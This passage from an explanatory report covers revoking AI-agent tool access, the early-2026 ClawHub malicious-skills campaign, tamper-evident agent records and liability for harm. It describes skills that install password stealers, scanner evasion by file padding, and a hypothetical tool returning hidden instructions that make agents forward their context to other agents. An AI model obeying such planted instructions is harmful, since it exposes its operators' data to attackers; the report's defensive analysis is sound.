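| Check at each call | The service asks the issuer before it carries out a call | Almost none, except for calls already under way | Every call waits for an answer, and calls fail if the issuer is unreachable |

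*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that a token is extremely hard to revoke if a service can check it entirely offline. The paper suggests making tokens expire after about five minutes as one compromise, though renewing them slows the agents down.

Suppose the customs service issues one-hour tokens and checks that a tool is still approved before it renews one. The tariff tool received its token at 14:00, and the publisher withdraws the tool at 14:10. The token works until 15:00, when the service refuses to renew it, so the tool keeps its access for another 50 minutes. In general,

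remaining access = time of issue + 1 hour − time of withdrawal.

This can't exceed one hour, because the service issued the last token before the withdrawal. If withdrawals happen at random times, the average is 30 minutes.

The limit holds only if the service is notified of the withdrawal at once. If the service updates its own list every ten minutes, the longest delay is 70 minutes. The attenuation rule prevents delegation from extending access further, because a delegated token may not outlast the one it came from. Without the rule, the purchasing agent could give the broker's agent a fresh one-hour token at 14:59, which would extend access until 15:59, and the broker's agent could then do the same for another agent.

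At one call per second, the tool could make 3,600 more calls in an hour. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore recommends limiting the number of operations instead of the time. With a limit of 20 calls per token, an agent can make at most 20 calls with that token after the withdrawal, however fast it runs. Neither limit affects an installed copy that reads local files, since it needs no token for that.

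A revocation notice can also arrive without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway that handles tool calls starts to block the revoked access.
6. No further call takes effect.

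The researchers tested this on 16 cloud machines, with two receiving systems that each passed notices to four gateways. When they cut one receiving system off from its gateways, it still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 calls took effect afterwards in each of 30 rounds. They had routed exactly 112 calls through the disconnected gateways, so the figure does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The test does show that an acknowledgement is weak evidence that a revocation has succeeded.

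In a further test, a live agent chose its own calls. With the same kind of fault, it made 145 changes to files and databases after the revocation. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. The retailer could run a similar check by making a harmless call to the withdrawn tool and confirming that it fails.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, the skill marketplace ClawHub had to withdraw hundreds of malicious skills. Attackers began uploading them in late January. Li and colleagues report that publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

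Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Of the 341, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills came with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was actually a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

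A separate investigation, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), counted 386 malicious skills. One account had published 354 of them, which were downloaded almost 7,000 times. Many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the skill's first paragraph, and the team found its first malicious skill within minutes.

Later counts vary widely. Li and colleagues report that the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5. Koi counted 824 on February 16, out of more than 10,700 skills. The two companies may have treated copies differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts, and its count includes each copy. Because attackers republish skills, removing one entry may achieve little.

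Koi publicly disclosed the campaign on February 1, five days after the earliest upload in OpenSourceMalware's timeline, and gave ClawHub the full list for removal. ClawHub had deleted the main publisher's account by the time of OpenSourceMalware's February 3 update, but most of the skills were still available in the project's official GitHub repository, and its maintainers apparently did not plan to remove them. None of these investigations gives removal times for individual skills.

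Later removals were sometimes slow. Unit 42 found that a skill that another security company had exposed in March was still available for download in mid-May. Its author had added 22 megabytes of padding to one file, because many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted this skill and four others after Unit 42 reported them. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of the registry from April 20, but could identify only 23 of them in the registry on July 15. ClawHub had labelled 19 of those as malicious and the other four as suspicious.

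Removing the entries left the skills on machines where users had already installed them. Koi released a scanner that compares installed skills with its list, but users had to hear about it and run it themselves. The investigators did not report how many installed copies remained.

Deleting a copy of the skill was often not enough either, because the password-stealing program was separate from it. Unit 42 also describes skills that set up scheduled jobs, which kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. One of the attackers' servers was still in use more than three months after the first reports. A victim therefore had to find the program and any scheduled jobs, and then change every password the program could have read.

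### A compromised tool in a shared registry

ClawHub at least had one operator who could delete an entry. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case on the open internet, in which agents from many companies rely on one community-maintained tool server, perhaps to get market data or look up regulations. An attacker compromises the server, and the harm spreads among companies that have no dealings with one another.

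| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker contributes a routine-looking update or takes over the server | The publisher and the registry's operator | Sign releases and examine updates |
| The tool returns correct data with hidden instructions, such as a request to forward the agent's context | The operators of the agents that call it | Treat results as untrusted, remove anything that looks like an instruction, and keep a copy of the response |
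| Agents summarise the result for other agents, and the instructions travel with the summary | Each operator, for its own agents | Apply the same precautions to messages from other agents |
| An investigator identifies the tool as the source | The registry's operator | Withdraw the tool and notify the software that uses it |
| The instructions are running at dozens of companies | Each company, for its own systems only | Stop its agents, cancel credentials and share what it knows |

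Signing helps if the attacker takes over the server, but not if the maintainers accept the harmful update and sign it themselves. Withdrawing the tool at the fourth stage is also too late for an agent that received the instructions in another agent's summary. That agent may never have called the tool, so its operator might ignore the withdrawal notice.

Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can stop the spread at the last stage. Stock exchanges can halt trading, and software registries can restore earlier versions, but nobody has organised an equivalent across many agent platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other companies' work to contain an attack. Credentials are similarly hard to revoke. Without a central provider that stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably tell them all that it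 is no longer valid.

### What a record of sharing must contain

To warn the broker, the publisher first has to find out that the broker has the tool. If every company keeps a record each time its agents pass on a tool, the retailer's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "record": 212,
  "from": "retailer's purchasing agent",
  "to": "customs broker's agent",
  "tool": "lookup_tariff 1.4.0, SHA-256 9f2c...",
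  "received_in": "shipping firm's record 87, SHA-256 c41a...",
  "permission": "none stated",
  "approved_by": "no person",
  "time": "13:42",
  "previous_record": "SHA-256 5be0..."
}
```

The `to` field identifies the tool's recipients, and `received_in` points back towards its source. The publisher can ask the shipping firm, which names the retailer, which names the broker. The search ends early if any company didn't keep a record or refuses to share it. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies on a shared platform agree on common identities for their agents and that each company sign its own records.

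Finding the cause of the harm takes more detail about what each agent did. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the software applied, and their result
- any human approval, including what the person saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the material that the agent had read
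- hashes of the agent's software and skills
- who delegated the task, and with what authority

The `previous_record` field makes tampering visible. Each record contains the hash of the one before it:

h₁ = H(record 1)
h₂ = H(record 2, which contains h₁)
h₃ = H(record 3, which contains h₂)

If the retailer edits record 1 to hide that its agent passed on the tool, the hash of record 1 changes and no longer matches the h₁ in record 2. The retailer could then rewrite all the later records to match. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that a complete rewrite can be detected only if someone outside the retailer saved the latest hash beforehand. To allow this check, the retailer could send its latest hash to the shipping firm every hour or post it in a public log. The paper also describes how to erase old confidential details without breaking the chain, by including only their hashes in the linked records.

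Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, for companies that have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. In their tests, the complete system detected every edited, deleted or reordered record and every attempt to show different people different histories. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30. Few agent systems seem to offer such protection. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works and found no clear evidence of tamper-evident records in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared.

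An unaltered record can still be false or incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not guarantee that every event reaches their recorder, or that entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. Detecting an omission requires a second record that the agent does not write.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email was sent, but the authorisation server's log contains no approval for it. If that log is complete, it disproves the firm's claim. If it is lost, nobody can settle the question. Even complete records would not show what the person who clicked understood, or who is legally responsible.

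Records of sharing also do not prove that a tool caused the harm. The broker may have received the tariff tool at 13:42 but lost its passwords at 13:50 through a different program. Investigators would still need to examine the tool's code or find evidence that it connected to the attacker's server.

### Who should answer for the harm

The publisher is the strongest candidate to be held responsible for the code, because it controls each release and is usually the only party that can correct it. But the publisher may itself be the victim of an attack, or may be impossible to find. Nobody had verified the identities of ClawHub's publishers, for example. An agent may also have written the tool. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Even then, a person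 or company chose to run the agent and could be held responsible for what it published.

A registry's operator can remove a tool for everyone who looks there and notice when one account has uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills. But no scanner catches everything, and making operators fully liable for every entry might lead them to accept only large publishers. The argument for holding an operator responsible is much stronger if the operator received a specific warning about a tool and left it available.

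The shipping firm may know nothing about the code, but the retailer considered the tool because the firm's agent recommended it. The firm may also be the only party that knows whom its agent told about the tool. Making the firm pay for the harm caused by every tool its agent mentions would discourage useful recommendations. It seems fairer to hold the firm responsible for what its agent claimed, such as having tested the tool, and to expect the firm to pass on any withdrawal notice it receives.

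The retailer chose its agent's permissions and had the last chance to refuse the tool. Its suppliers may have no contract with anyone else in the chain, so they will probably turn to the retailer first if their data leaks. But the retailer cannot inspect code on another company's server, and if the recipient always bore the whole loss, the other companies would have less reason to be careful. The retailer is also a sharing party, because its agent passed the tool to the broker.

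Existing rules only partly settle who is responsible. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao and colleagues report that this requirement starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute, and an agent that orders mugs would probably not count as high-risk. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It compensates individuals rather than companies, so the retailer could not use it to recover its own losses.

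Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government identifies who can act on each risk, but makes no policy recommendations and does not assign liability. It suggests that companies on a shared platform agree in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and periods for cancelling a deal. The retailer and the shipping firm could put such terms in their contract, along with a deadline for passing on withdrawal notices. The contract would not bind the broker or an unknown publisher, so the retailer would need a separate agreement with the broker before its agent shared any tools there.
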